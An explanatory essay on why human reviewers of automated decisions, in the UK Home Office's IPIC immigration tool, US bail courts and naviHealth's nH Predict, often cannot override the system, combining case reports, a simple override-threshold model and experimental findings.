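# When human overseers have less discretion than the automated systems they review

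## What does it mean for a reviewer to have less discretion than the system?

In human oversight of automated decision-making, a person (the reviewer) checks what a computer system recommends or decides, before or after the result takes effect. Governments rely on it in welfare and immigration, banks in lending, insurers in claims, and online platforms in taking down posts. The usual argument for it is that a person can catch errors and notice circumstances the software wasn't built to handle. This assumes that the reviewer is free to reach a different answer. Often the reviewer's employer has made it harder to disagree with the system than to agree, or has provided a form with no option to disagree.

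The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, runs a tool of this sort called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC. It sorts through records of people subject to immigration control and recommends some of them for enforcement action. The Home Office piloted it in 2016 and began using a live version in 2018. Officials write "business rules", each a set of conditions for including or excluding a record, and the program applies them to a wide pool of records and lists the matches in order of priority. It doesn't use machine learning. Much of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a legal complaint by a London campaign group that spent a year obtaining training guides from the ministry under freedom of information law. According to the complaint, the Home Office uses IPIC to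 prepare people for removal from the country, trace people who have absconded, and identify people whom officers might detain when they come in to report, among other uses.

A caseworker who opens a recommendation can accept it, reject it or put it on hold. Accepting takes a click and requires no reason. To reject, the caseworker must choose an entry from a drop-down menu headed "why do you want to reject this case", can add a written explanation, and should then update other Home Office databases so that the program does not put the same person forward again. Under several of the rule sets, staff have five days to change an acceptance and twenty to change a rejection. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* drew attention to this imbalance in October 2024 and asked what would stop officials with a backlog from approving recommendations without examining them.

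The Home Office disputes this description. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that staff "are encouraged to reject" recommendations they think inappropriate and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections (*Decision notice*, 2024). It also said that accepting a recommendation does not by itself trigger any action, because someone still has to enter the action in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this account, but the dispute was about which documents the ministry could withhold, and the ICO did not rule on whether the review satisfied data protection law.

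Parts of the reply are sound. In the guide for one rule set, which picks people who could report to the authorities digitally, the Home Office tells users that they must complete the set-up themselves after accepting. It also gives a sensible purpose for the rejection menu, which is to find faults in the rules and the data. But officials can also be wrong to accept, and those are the mistakes that may lead to someone's detention, so a record of why they accepted would be at least as useful.

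The Home Office's evaluation of the pilot recorded an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous process, and found that staff disproportionately often chose the catch-all reason "not listed" when they rejected a recommendation. Privacy International takes this as a sign that the Home Office knew of the risk of rubber-stamping. On its own, though, the higher acceptance rate could just as well mean that the program was finding more suitable cases.

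In the complaint, filed on 18 August 2025, Privacy International asks the regulator to stop the Home Office from processing data with IPIC and a sister tool, partly on the ground that the human review is too limited to count legally as human involvement. Computer Weekly reported in *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* that an investigation was under way. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no outcome, and no ruling on IPIC appears to have followed by early December. In October, Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a study for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, listed IPIC among the systems that the immigration authorities were trying out or using.

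### Discretion, defaults and the cost of disagreeing

*Discretion* is the room a decision-maker has to choose among outcomes without breaking a rule or incurring a penalty. A caseworker who may reject a recommendation on any sensible ground has a good deal of discretion on paper. That discretion shrinks if a manager holds every rejection against the caseworker, even though the rules haven't changed. The Home Office points out that staff may reject recommendations, which concerns the rules. It also says that it sets no targets, which concerns penalties, and nothing in the disclosed guides contradicts this.

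The *default decision* is the outcome that stands if the reviewer does nothing or simply clicks to accept. In many systems both lead to the same outcome, but in IPIC they lead to different ones. According to the Home Office, a recommendation that nobody opens leads to no enforcement. However, caseworkers have a queue to clear, and a case on hold stays on hold until someone accepts or rejects it. Once a caseworker opens the case, accepting takes the least effort.

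An *override* is a reviewer's decision to replace the system's output with a different one, which in IPIC means a rejection. The *override cost* is the additional time, paperwork, need for permission, loss of pay or blame that a reviewer faces for disagreeing rather than agreeing. Both answers in IPIC bring some work, since an accepted digital-reporting case needs setting up by hand and a rejected one needs a correction in another database. Only the difference is an override cost, and in IPIC it may be modest. For some rule sets, a rejection could conceivably be quicker. But the guides do establish that reviewers must give a reason for every rejection and don't have to give one for any acceptance.

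### Four ways to bind a reviewer

An employer can restrict a reviewer more than the system by allowing narrower criteria, less time or less information, or by penalizing disagreement more heavily. These four constraints often occur together, and IPIC shows some more clearly than others.

*Narrower criteria.* From November 2022 the Home Office used a sister tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, in its quarterly reviews of people it tracks by GPS as a condition of immigration bail. Staff entered information about a person, and the tool calculated a "harm score" that set the minimum time the person had to wear an ankle tag. It then recommended either keeping the tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint reader. It could not recommend ending the tracking, and it generated no form for doing so. Yet according to Privacy International's reading of a 2024 High Court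 judgment, the quarterly review is how the Home Office meets its duty not to track people where tracking is impractical or breaches their human rights.

Reviewers completed 1,768 of these reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023. They kept the ankle tag in 1,542 cases, switched to the handheld device in 210 and ended tracking in 16, or 0.9%. Those 16 cases show that reviewers could go beyond the listed options, but we cannot tell from the figures how many of the other 1,752 people should have come off tracking altogether. The quality checks also seem to have favoured keeping people on the ankle tag. Judging by the training materials, a checker could send back a decision to take someone off the tag, but could only report feedback on a decision to keep it on. The Home Office says that it dropped the tool in August 2023 for lack of evidence that it made reviews more efficient, but Privacy International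 has a letter from May 2024 that still refers to an automated recommendation.

A reviewer can also have less time than the system. A program can run its rules over a whole database before a caseworker has finished one file, so some imbalance is unavoidable, but the employer decides how much worse to make it. In IPIC, the known time limits apply to changing a decision, not to the initial review. A caseworker has a quarter as much time to change an acceptance as to change a rejection, and in the digital-reporting guide the Home Office tells staff to reverse an acceptance only if there has been a mistake. For failed applications to the EU Settlement Scheme, the residence route for European citizens after Brexit, both acceptances and rejections take effect when the next weekly batch of cases arrives.

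A reviewer may have less information than the system, though this is not clearly true of caseworkers using IPIC. The program's inputs include travel details, criminal records, known associates, markers of poor health and data from electronic tags, and the caseworker sees tabs with headings such as "barriers", "harm" and "vulnerability". Under several rule sets, the Home Office tells staff to check its two main casework databases as well, which may hold facts that IPIC never used. The guides contain no instructions on how to weigh what staff find there. To detain someone lawfully, an official has to balance the likely time to removal against the person's vulnerability and the risk to the public, sometimes with expert evidence to consider. The person might be able to supply missing facts, but the Home Office does not tell people that IPIC has selected them, so they have no occasion to comment.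 The caseworker's queue also consists of people who matched the rules, so caseworkers learn little from it about similar people who did not.

IPIC's compulsory menu is a mild example of making disagreement harder. Experiments would have to show how much this kind of difficulty changes what reviewers decide, but it can be great enough that correction almost stops. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes how the Home Office replaced its border information system with one called Helios on 2 October 2024. (This reprimand, dated 25 November 2026, is unrelated to the IPIC complaint.) Under the old system, a dedicated team had corrected errors in real time. Helios users could not amend a record and had to report errors to whoever owned the source data, but the Home Office gave them no dedicated channel for doing so and told them to leave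 personal information out of their reports. The regulator found that this made it virtually impossible to identify the record in question. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. The Home Office did not introduce a temporary reporting system until October 2025, and in the meantime wrong entries led officers to hold people for extra checks. Helios stores records and, unlike IPIC, makes no recommendations, but an officer who could see that an entry was wrong was in the same position as a reviewer who can see that an output is wrong and has no practical way to change it.

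### Whose discretion is it?

An obvious objection is that software has no discretion. IPIC applies its conditions and returns a list; it cannot let somebody off or take a second look at a hard case. Even a caseworker limited to a drop-down menu has some choice, so it seems confused to say that the reviewer has less discretion than the system.

Taken literally, the objection is correct. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, 2002) provides the useful reply. It examines how computers changed large agencies that apply the law to many people, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as cases. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and have wide discretion over each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle the cases, but they fill in fields on a computer that leads them through the decision, so they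 have less discretion. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles the ordinary case from start to finish. For example, a camera photographs a number plate and a program issues the fine. The remaining staff design the systems, manage the flow of data or answer questions from the public.

Bovens and Zouridis argued that along this path, discretion passes to the people who turn the law into software rather than disappearing. Statutes contain vague words, and somebody has to decide how to represent each one as a yes-or-no field. A system designer makes that choice once for everybody, usually out of sight, whereas an official at a counter made it case by case in front of the person affected.

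The officials who write IPIC's business rules decide which facts make a person a candidate for removal. Managers decide which enforcement action a group of caseworkers will work on. Under some rule sets, users can also filter the queue by age or nationality, and the Home Office's equality assessment described using these filters to find people for charter flights. "The system's discretion" is shorthand for the discretion of these officials, whose choices reach the caseworker as a recommendation.

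The shorthand needs more care with machine learning. Bovens and Zouridis were writing about programs whose rules people had written, but in a model trained on past data, nobody wrote the rule that produced a given score. People still exercised discretion when they chose the data, the outcome for the model to predict and the score that triggers a consequence for a person, though it can be much harder to say who exercised it.

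The discretion of a scattered group of designers and managers is hard to measure, so we can mostly rely on a simpler comparison of whose answer stands without having to be defended. In IPIC, a caseworker can accept the recommendation with a click but must give a reason for a contrary answer. In the tag reviews, a decision to keep the tag went through, while a decision to remove it could be sent back for amendment. This comparison doesn't show who is right. If the software is right more often than the staff, an employer may have good grounds for making the staff explain their disagreements.

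These constraints differ from *automation bias*, a reviewer's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The organisation imposes the constraints, and even a caseworker who distrusted computers entirely would face the same menu and five-day limit. If the Home Office removed the menu, a trusting caseworker might still click accept. The two problems are hard to tell apart from outside because both lead to few overrides, as does a system that is usually right. But they need different remedies, since training may help a reviewer who trusts the machine too much but will not add a missing option to a form. Privacy International sometimes conflates the two, criticising the Home Office for thin training and the design of the screen together.

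## How do time limits and penalties change a reviewer's decisions?

Penalties and effort can lead even a reviewer free of automation bias to approve everything, as a short calculation shows. It assumes the reviewer gives whichever answer is likely to burden them less, counting both effort and penalties. This is a crude picture of a conscientious official, but it shows which answers a given set of penalties encourages.

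### The override threshold

Suppose a case has only two possible answers, so that if the system's output is wrong, the other answer is right. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the output is wrong. Let A be the penalty for accepting a wrong output, and W the penalty for overriding a right one. These penalties include blame, lost pay, and a supervisor's irritation. Let c be the extra effort that overriding takes, whether or not the override is correct.

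Accepting costs the reviewer A with probability q, so its expected cost is qA. Overriding costs W with probability 1 − q, and c for certain, so its expected cost is (1 − q)W + c. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

qA > (1 − q)W + c.

Moving the terms with q to one side gives q(A + W) > c + W, and therefore

q > (c + W) / (A + W).

The right-hand side is the override threshold. If the two penalties are equal and disagreeing takes no extra effort, the threshold is one half, and the reviewer overrides whenever the system seems more likely to be wrong than right. More effort raises the threshold, and a heavier penalty for accepting errors lowers it. If the effort of disagreeing, c, is larger than the penalty for accepting an error, A, the threshold is above 1, and a reviewer who follows the rule accepts even an output they know to be wrong.

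Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Some cases contain a warning sign, such as a date that doesn't match the rest of the file. The sign appears in 80 of the cases with wrong outputs and 45 of those with right ones. A reviewer who sees it knows that 80 out of 125 such outputs are wrong, so q is 0.64. Without the sign, only 20 out of 875 are wrong, so q is about 0.02.

With both penalties at 1 and no extra effort, the threshold is 0.5 and the reviewer overrides all 125 flagged outputs. This corrects 80 errors, introduces 45 and misses 20, which leaves 65 errors instead of 100.

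Now suppose that the reviewer's penalty for accepting a wrong output is only 0.2, because most of the blame falls on the software. The penalty for a mistaken override is still 1, and a form adds a burden of 0.1 to every override. The threshold rises to 1.1/1.2, or about 0.92. The reviewer still sees the warning sign and knows that the output is probably wrong, but overrides nothing, and all 100 errors remain. Most of the harm comes from the uneven penalties. Simplifying the form would not change the reviewer's decisions, because even removing it would lower the threshold only to 0.83, which is still too high. Keeping the form but making the penalties equal would lower the threshold to 0.55, which would do no harm.

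The uneven penalties also make the reviewer's approval useless as evidence that an output is correct. When the penalties are equal, about 2% of approved outputs are wrong, so approval gives a claimant or a court some reassurance. When they are uneven, the reviewer approves every output, even after examining it carefully, and 10% of approved outputs are wrong, the same share as before review.

Automation bias affects q rather than the threshold. A biased reviewer under equal penalties might see the warning sign and put the chance of error at 0.3 when it is really 0.64. In practice, an employer can influence both q and the threshold. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) list workload, accountability and screen design among the factors psychologists connect with automation bias, and note that the organisation using the system controls several of them.

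### When there is no time to look

The reviewer in the example found the warning sign without effort. Suppose instead that finding it takes four minutes and the quota allows two. Then q stays at the base rate of 0.1 for every case, and even a reviewer with equal penalties accepts everything. Changing the penalties cannot fix this, because a threshold below 0.1 would make the reviewer override all 1,000 outputs, including the 900 right ones. A quota, such as those health insurers have set for their reviewers, can therefore stop reviewers from correcting errors even in an organisation that never punishes an override.

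When the time is flexible, the reviewer has to decide whether looking is worth the effort. With equal penalties, looking cuts the expected penalty from 0.1 to 0.065 per case, so it is worth at most 0.035. With the uneven penalties, looking is worth nothing, because no sign the reviewer could find would raise q above 0.92.

Checking also becomes less worthwhile as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to find. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the resulting problem the human-AI contracting paradox. They argue that more reliable systems can make it harder and more expensive to motivate the people who oversee them, according to a Knowledge at Wharton summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If an employer pays a fixed amount per correct answer, the pay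 needed to sustain a given level of checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the system's error rate. When errors fall from one in ten to one in a hundred, this minimum rises tenfold. More complex schemes based on accuracy, including random spot checks, can at best slow the growth.

Yin and colleagues propose that employers deliberately give reviewers a wrong output in a small share of cases and pay a bonus for each one they correct. The reward for checking then depends on the number of planted errors and the size of the bonus, even if the system rarely fails on its own. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to check only the cases that look planted. In their proofs, Yin and colleagues also assume that reviewers know the system's error rate and weigh only pay against effort.

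### When the recommendation itself makes a mistake feel worse

W can rise even if an employer announces no penalty. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modelled a person who feels an additional loss when they make a mistake by going against a recommendation. Their main example is a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial or jail them. The judge can err by jailing someone who would have behaved, or by releasing someone who commits a crime or misses court.

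Suppose each mistake carries a penalty of 1. Without a recommendation, the judge releases anyone whose chance of misconduct is at most 0.5. Now suppose the penalty for a mistaken release rises by 1 if the software recommended jail. The judge then releases a defendant against that recommendation only if the chance of misconduct is at most 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or one third. The judge would therefore jail a defendant with a 0.4 chance of misconduct whom they would have released without the recommendation, even if they learned nothing from it. In the notation above, W rises from 1 to 2 and the override threshold from 0.5 to 0.67.

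McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why people might feel this additional loss. The first is institutional. A doctor who harms a patient is more exposed to a lawsuit if they departed from accepted practice, and a manager can explain a bad hire more easily if the candidate did well on the pre-employment test. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If a person treats the recommended action as the starting point and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, a mistake made against the recommendation feels twice as bad as the same mistake made without one.

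They proved that a stronger aversion of this kind makes people follow recommendations at least as often as before and never improves the results, because people make less use of what only they know. In one example, the person and the software each have one independent piece of evidence, and the right answer depends on the sum of the two. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person alone is wrong 25% of the time, and a person who uses the recommendation freely is wrong 12.5% of the time. A person who is too afraid to ever release someone when the software recommends jail is wrong 18.75% of the time, so fear removes half the benefit of the software. This person still does better with the recommendation than without it, but someone with a strong fear who knows much more than the software can do worse with it.

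McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat penalty for every departure from the recommendation, right or wrong, which gives the same threshold derived above. Unlike the fear of being wrong, a large enough flat penalty stops even a reviewer who is certain that the recommendation is mistaken. Their conclusion that adherence makes results worse depends on the reviewer and the organisation otherwise agreeing about how bad each mistake is. If they disagree, making the reviewer favour the recommendation may bring decisions closer to what the organisation wants.

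### Blame in the bail courts

A 2011 Kentucky law intended to make judges demand money bail less often made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. In each case, a court officer briefed a judge by phone and could mention whether a checklist rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for all defendants rated low or moderate risk. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, but judges had been granting such release in only 32%. The state did not change how it calculated the ratings, so the law gave judges who already used them no new information about a defendant's risk.

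Release without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of that rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the ratings. Albright estimates that they had previously used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she estimates that the recommendation itself raised release without money bail by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

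Effort can't explain the result, because a judge who wanted to override only had to give the officer a reason, such as "flight risk". Albright thinks the recommendation worked by shifting blame. The public can see when a released defendant commits a crime but not whether a jailed one would have, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. After the law passed, a judge could blame the legislature for a bad release. The recommendation protected judges who followed it from blame, which lowers A, whereas in McLaughlin and Spiess's model it exposes people who depart from it to blame, which raises W. Either change raises the override threshold. The court data don't measure blame directly, however, and some judges may simply have thought they should respect a policy that elected lawmakers had adopted.

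Elections increase the scrutiny judges face without changing the law they apply. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before competitive partisan elections, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, so the judges were probably not responding to new information about the algorithm. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so the additional compliance seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

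### Experiments with time and pay

The laboratory evidence on time pressure is weaker than one would expect from the arithmetic. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology experiment, participants used AI advice to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI) to 1 (complete agreement), their reliance averaged 0.49 in 280 assessments without time pressure and 0.55 in 280 with it. Their confidence barely changed. The difference in average reliance was in the expected direction, but small.

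*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure slightly reduced accuracy. Participants became less likely to adopt good advice and less likely to resist bad advice, so they seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. This differs from the simple calculation, which predicts that hurried reviewers will accept everything. When the pressure came from a threatened loss of money, participants took longer over their decisions.

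Pay had larger effects in an experiment reported in *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025). The paper begins with a rule much like the override threshold. A person who can accept the AI's answer or work out their own will accept the AI's, even when they are more accurate than it is, if the difference in accuracy is smaller than the effort divided by the stakes. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.1 and a right answer is worth 1 more than a wrong one, someone nine percentage points more accurate than the AI still does better by accepting its answer.

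They then gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's suggestion on the screen. One group earned six pence for each correct answer. A second earned three pence, plus another three if they had worked out the answer themselves. The third earned three pence, plus another six if they had worked out the answer themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI confidence was low |
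|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses got people to stop automatically accepting the AI's answers, but only the targeted one improved accuracy, mostly on images where human judgement was useful. The last row probably includes some genuine agreement, since people who attempt more images will independently reach the AI's answer more often. But several participants said they had chosen to solve images even when they agreed with the AI, in order to collect the bonus. An employer who measured diligence by how often staff declined to click "accept" would have rated the group with a bonus on every image the most diligent, although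 it was the least accurate. All three groups had the same time limit, so the experiment cannot show the effect of a longer one.

Paying reviewers for accuracy may also leave some habits unchanged. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying participants for accuracy made them ask for AI advice less often and answer correctly more often when it was available. But they were still less willing to say they didn't know than they were without AI. This matters for reviewers who should refer doubtful cases to someone else.

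### Having to give reasons

A duty to justify overrides, like the one in the Home Office's IPIC tool, adds to c. A duty to justify every decision should not, since it takes reviewers the same effort whether they accept or override. But it may not make them think for themselves, because they can borrow the system's reasons as well as its recommendation. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, had 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out a policy. At four points in the analysis, and again for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. On the four analytical choices, participants took the agent's side 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. The effect on the final recommendation was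 smaller and statistically uncertain.

When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Written reasons can therefore look like independent judgement even when they repeat the system's arguments. However, neither option was wrong, so following the agent was not an error. Participants might also have been more careful if they had known in advance that they would have to explain their choices.

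No one penalised these participants for disagreeing, but the override threshold helps explain their behaviour. When two options are equally good, q is 0.5. If penalties are equal and disagreeing takes even a little effort, the threshold is above 0.5, so the participant goes with the agent's preference.

When the system supplies its own reasons, q may fall. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Over 3,002 decisions, people with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject an idea. They agreed more when the rationale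 was more persuasive and more consistent across criteria.

Two versions of the results differ on whether this deference did harm. In one, both groups with AI outperformed people working alone. In the other, described in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade report on later results, only recommendations without explanations improved decisions, and explanations made evaluators less likely to challenge errors. People given only a recommendation did better than people working alone in both versions, so a rise in agreement does not prove that oversight has failed.

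### Where the calculation fails

The calculation is least able to explain differences between people who face the same rules. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) examined risk assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and found little or no effect on incarceration rates, although the tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. This is compatible with Albright's result, because she measured the first bail decision, not incarceration. The brief also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Judges under one state law face roughly the same formal penalties, so most of this variation must have other causes. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that judges apply such tools inconsistently to different types of defendant, and that the organisations professionals work in influence how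 much they resist the tools.

Professional duty is one likely cause. A caseworker may be distressed by approving a wrongful detention, apart from any penalty a manager imposes. The formula can include this distress as an addition to A. In the example with uneven penalties, where nobody overrode anything, adding just over 0.5 to A would bring the threshold below 0.64, and the reviewer would again override all 125 flagged outputs. Duty can also discourage overrides, if a reviewer believes that fairness means treating everyone as the system does.

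This flexibility is also a weakness. If nobody measures the private cost, some value of it will fit almost any behaviour, so the formula predicts nothing. A better test is to observe the same reviewers before and after their penalties change, as the election study did.

Even a reviewer with a strong sense of duty can't find the 100 wrong outputs without looking for them, and can make time for that only by missing the quota or working unpaid.

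## What happened when health insurers held reviewers to an algorithm's answer?

Case managers at naviHealth, which manages rehabilitation care for American health insurers, had heavy caseloads and a target for how closely their patients' stays should match a computer's forecast. Ross and Herman (2023) reported this in a series for the health news outlet STAT, using internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of them anonymous. UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, has owned naviHealth since May 2020. It disputes much of the account, and patients and families are suing it in federal court in Minnesota.

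The patients had Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare is public health insurance for Americans over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide its benefits with public money. After a serious illness or operation, a patient may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days for people who keep meeting its criteria. When a private insurer stops paying after two or three weeks, the patient has to leave, pay the bill or appeal.

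### What nH Predict forecasts

naviHealth's program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay. A case manager enters the diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The program finds similar people in a database of six million past patients and produces an expected length of stay, a discharge date and an estimate of the help the patient will need afterwards. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it gave 17 days.

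That number describes how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that people also leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. A program trained on their stays will forecast short stays for similar patients. naviHealth would not say exactly where its data came from and could not point to a peer-reviewed test of the forecasts. Even a forecast that is right on average will be too short for people who recover more slowly than others with the same diagnosis.

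The forecast does have sensible uses. UnitedHealth Group explains in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that staff who know roughly when a patient will go home can arrange home care or order safety equipment in time. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that they had found nH Predict helpful. They objected to managers turning the forecast date into a target after the takeover.

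### Who could extend a stay

According to UnitedHealth's memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators (the case managers in STAT's reports) and about 122 medical directors work for naviHealth. The coordinators are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, and the medical directors are physicians. Coordinators may approve care but not deny it. When they review a patient's stay, they either authorise more days or refer the case to a medical director, since only a medical director can end the coverage.

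Under these rules, extending a patient's stay past the forecast is easier than cutting off payment, because a coordinator can approve the extension alone but needs a doctor to end payment. Ross and Herman's sources, however, said they had to press for extensions, that physicians made the final decision, and that most of their requests failed.

The rules were tighter for some patients. Until November 2023, naviHealth did not let frontline staff approve skilled nursing care for most people who already lived permanently in a nursing home. If such a person broke a hip and needed daily therapy after leaving hospital, staff had to send the request to a physician. Current and former employees said the physicians nearly always refused. naviHealth disputed this, but also said it did not know its denial rates. It said these cases were complex enough to need a doctor, and that it lifted the restriction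 after an internal review found that frontline staff could handle more of them. Medicare was also about to begin auditing insurers' denials, which may also explain the timing.

### The target of 1%

In 2022, naviHealth gave case managers the goal of keeping stays within 3% of the length nH Predict forecast. For 2023, it narrowed the goal to less than 1%. A target like this, which measures staff by how closely their decisions match a system's output, is an *adherence target*.

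Managers compared forecast and actual days for all of a case manager's patients combined. If the forecasts for ten patients added up to 100 days, the ten could stay for 101 days in total. A patient who needed five extra days could have them without breaking the target only if the other nine left a total of four days early.

The two years' targets may not be directly comparable. In the 2023 document, naviHealth specified that the total included "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If naviHealth had previously left these patients out, counting them would have offset some of the tightening, because a patient who leaves eight days early allows eight more days for other patients.

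Even so, 1% is a very small margin for one person's caseload. One case manager had 27 patients. If each is forecast to stay 17 days, the total is 459 days, and 1% of that is less than five days. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but individual stays vary around them for ordinary medical reasons, with a standard deviation of six days. The standard deviation of the total is 6 × √27, or about 31 days, almost 7% of the forecast total. A case manager who never allowed an unnecessary day would still exceed the 1% limit by chance about 44% of the time. With a 3% limit, they would exceed it about 33% of the time.

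The six days are an assumption, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact figure. Averaging over more patients reduces the chance variation slowly. With 500 patients, the same case manager would exceed the 1% limit about a quarter of the time. Over hundreds of thousands of patients, the variation would almost disappear, and a gap of more than 1% would indicate that something other than luck was lengthening stays.

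A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the company based the target on company-wide data and used it as one of several measures. The spokesperson said that supervisors would look for possible reasons if a case manager missed it, but would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee on it alone. That would be a defensible use of the target. But naviHealth listed it among one case manager's performance goals, and a presentation to a larger group tracked the group's monthly results against it.

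Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only former case manager Ross and Herman named, said supervisors held her personally to the 1% target for length of stay. naviHealth fired her in spring 2023. She said the reasons were missed performance goals, including that target, and late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Her dismissal can't show what would have happened to someone who missed only the 1% target. Other former employees said missing it could get them disciplined and possibly fired, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

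An extra day counted against the case manager even if the patient was plainly entitled to it, so the target worked like a flat penalty for overriding the algorithm. A successful appeal could also make the case manager's figures worse. Lynch said a supervisor told her that her patients were appealing too often, and another case manager described a meeting about the tens of thousands of days that appeals had added to stays.

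### What the physicians did

In 2021, naviHealth employees in at least two states noticed that physicians were ending payment for seriously ill patients whom staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare classes as skilled care. When staff complained that one physician repeatedly overturned their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told them to keep documenting their cases. naviHealth told STAT that it had not known of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read the whole file.

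In an earlier case, a physician used the forecast to argue against coverage. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was in a Wisconsin nursing home in June 2019, and nH Predict had estimated that she would stay 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that estimate in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Two days later her insurer denied further coverage, and it stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. Walter was not insured by UnitedHealth, which did not yet own naviHealth, so her case is weak evidence of how often its physicians do this now.

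The targets Ross and Herman describe applied to case managers, and the pressure on physicians is less clear. A doctor might overrule a therapist for good medical reasons, because of a heavy workload, or because the forecast seemed more objective than a colleague's notes.

### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth has consistently said that nH Predict is a guide and that physicians make every denial, applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. In its court memorandum, it says they do so without relying on the program. It acknowledges that care coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs care, although the coordinator has the final say over the schedule. It also says that since May 2023 coordinators have not used the program in any part of prior authorization, the approval a patient needs before care begins. This is consistent with what employees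 told STAT about staff using it to screen those requests until about that summer.

The company's account and the employees' account overlap more than the public argument suggests. Even if a physician signs every denial after applying the right criteria, the forecast could still affect who gets denied. It helps determine when someone first asks whether the patient should leave. If coordinators are afraid of missing a target, it also affects how many patients they refer to a physician instead of approving the days themselves. An honest physician would correct some bad referrals, but would never see a patient who had already gone home because a case manager persuaded the family it was time.

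The forecast was meant to solve a real problem. Nursing homes had long profited by keeping patients as long as possible, sometimes billing Medicare for unnecessary care. Most patients would rather be at home, where they are less exposed to infection. Executives at Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs naviHealth, reported in 2022 that it saved more than 20% per episode of care. That figure does not show how much of the saving came from cutting unnecessary days, which is the point in dispute.

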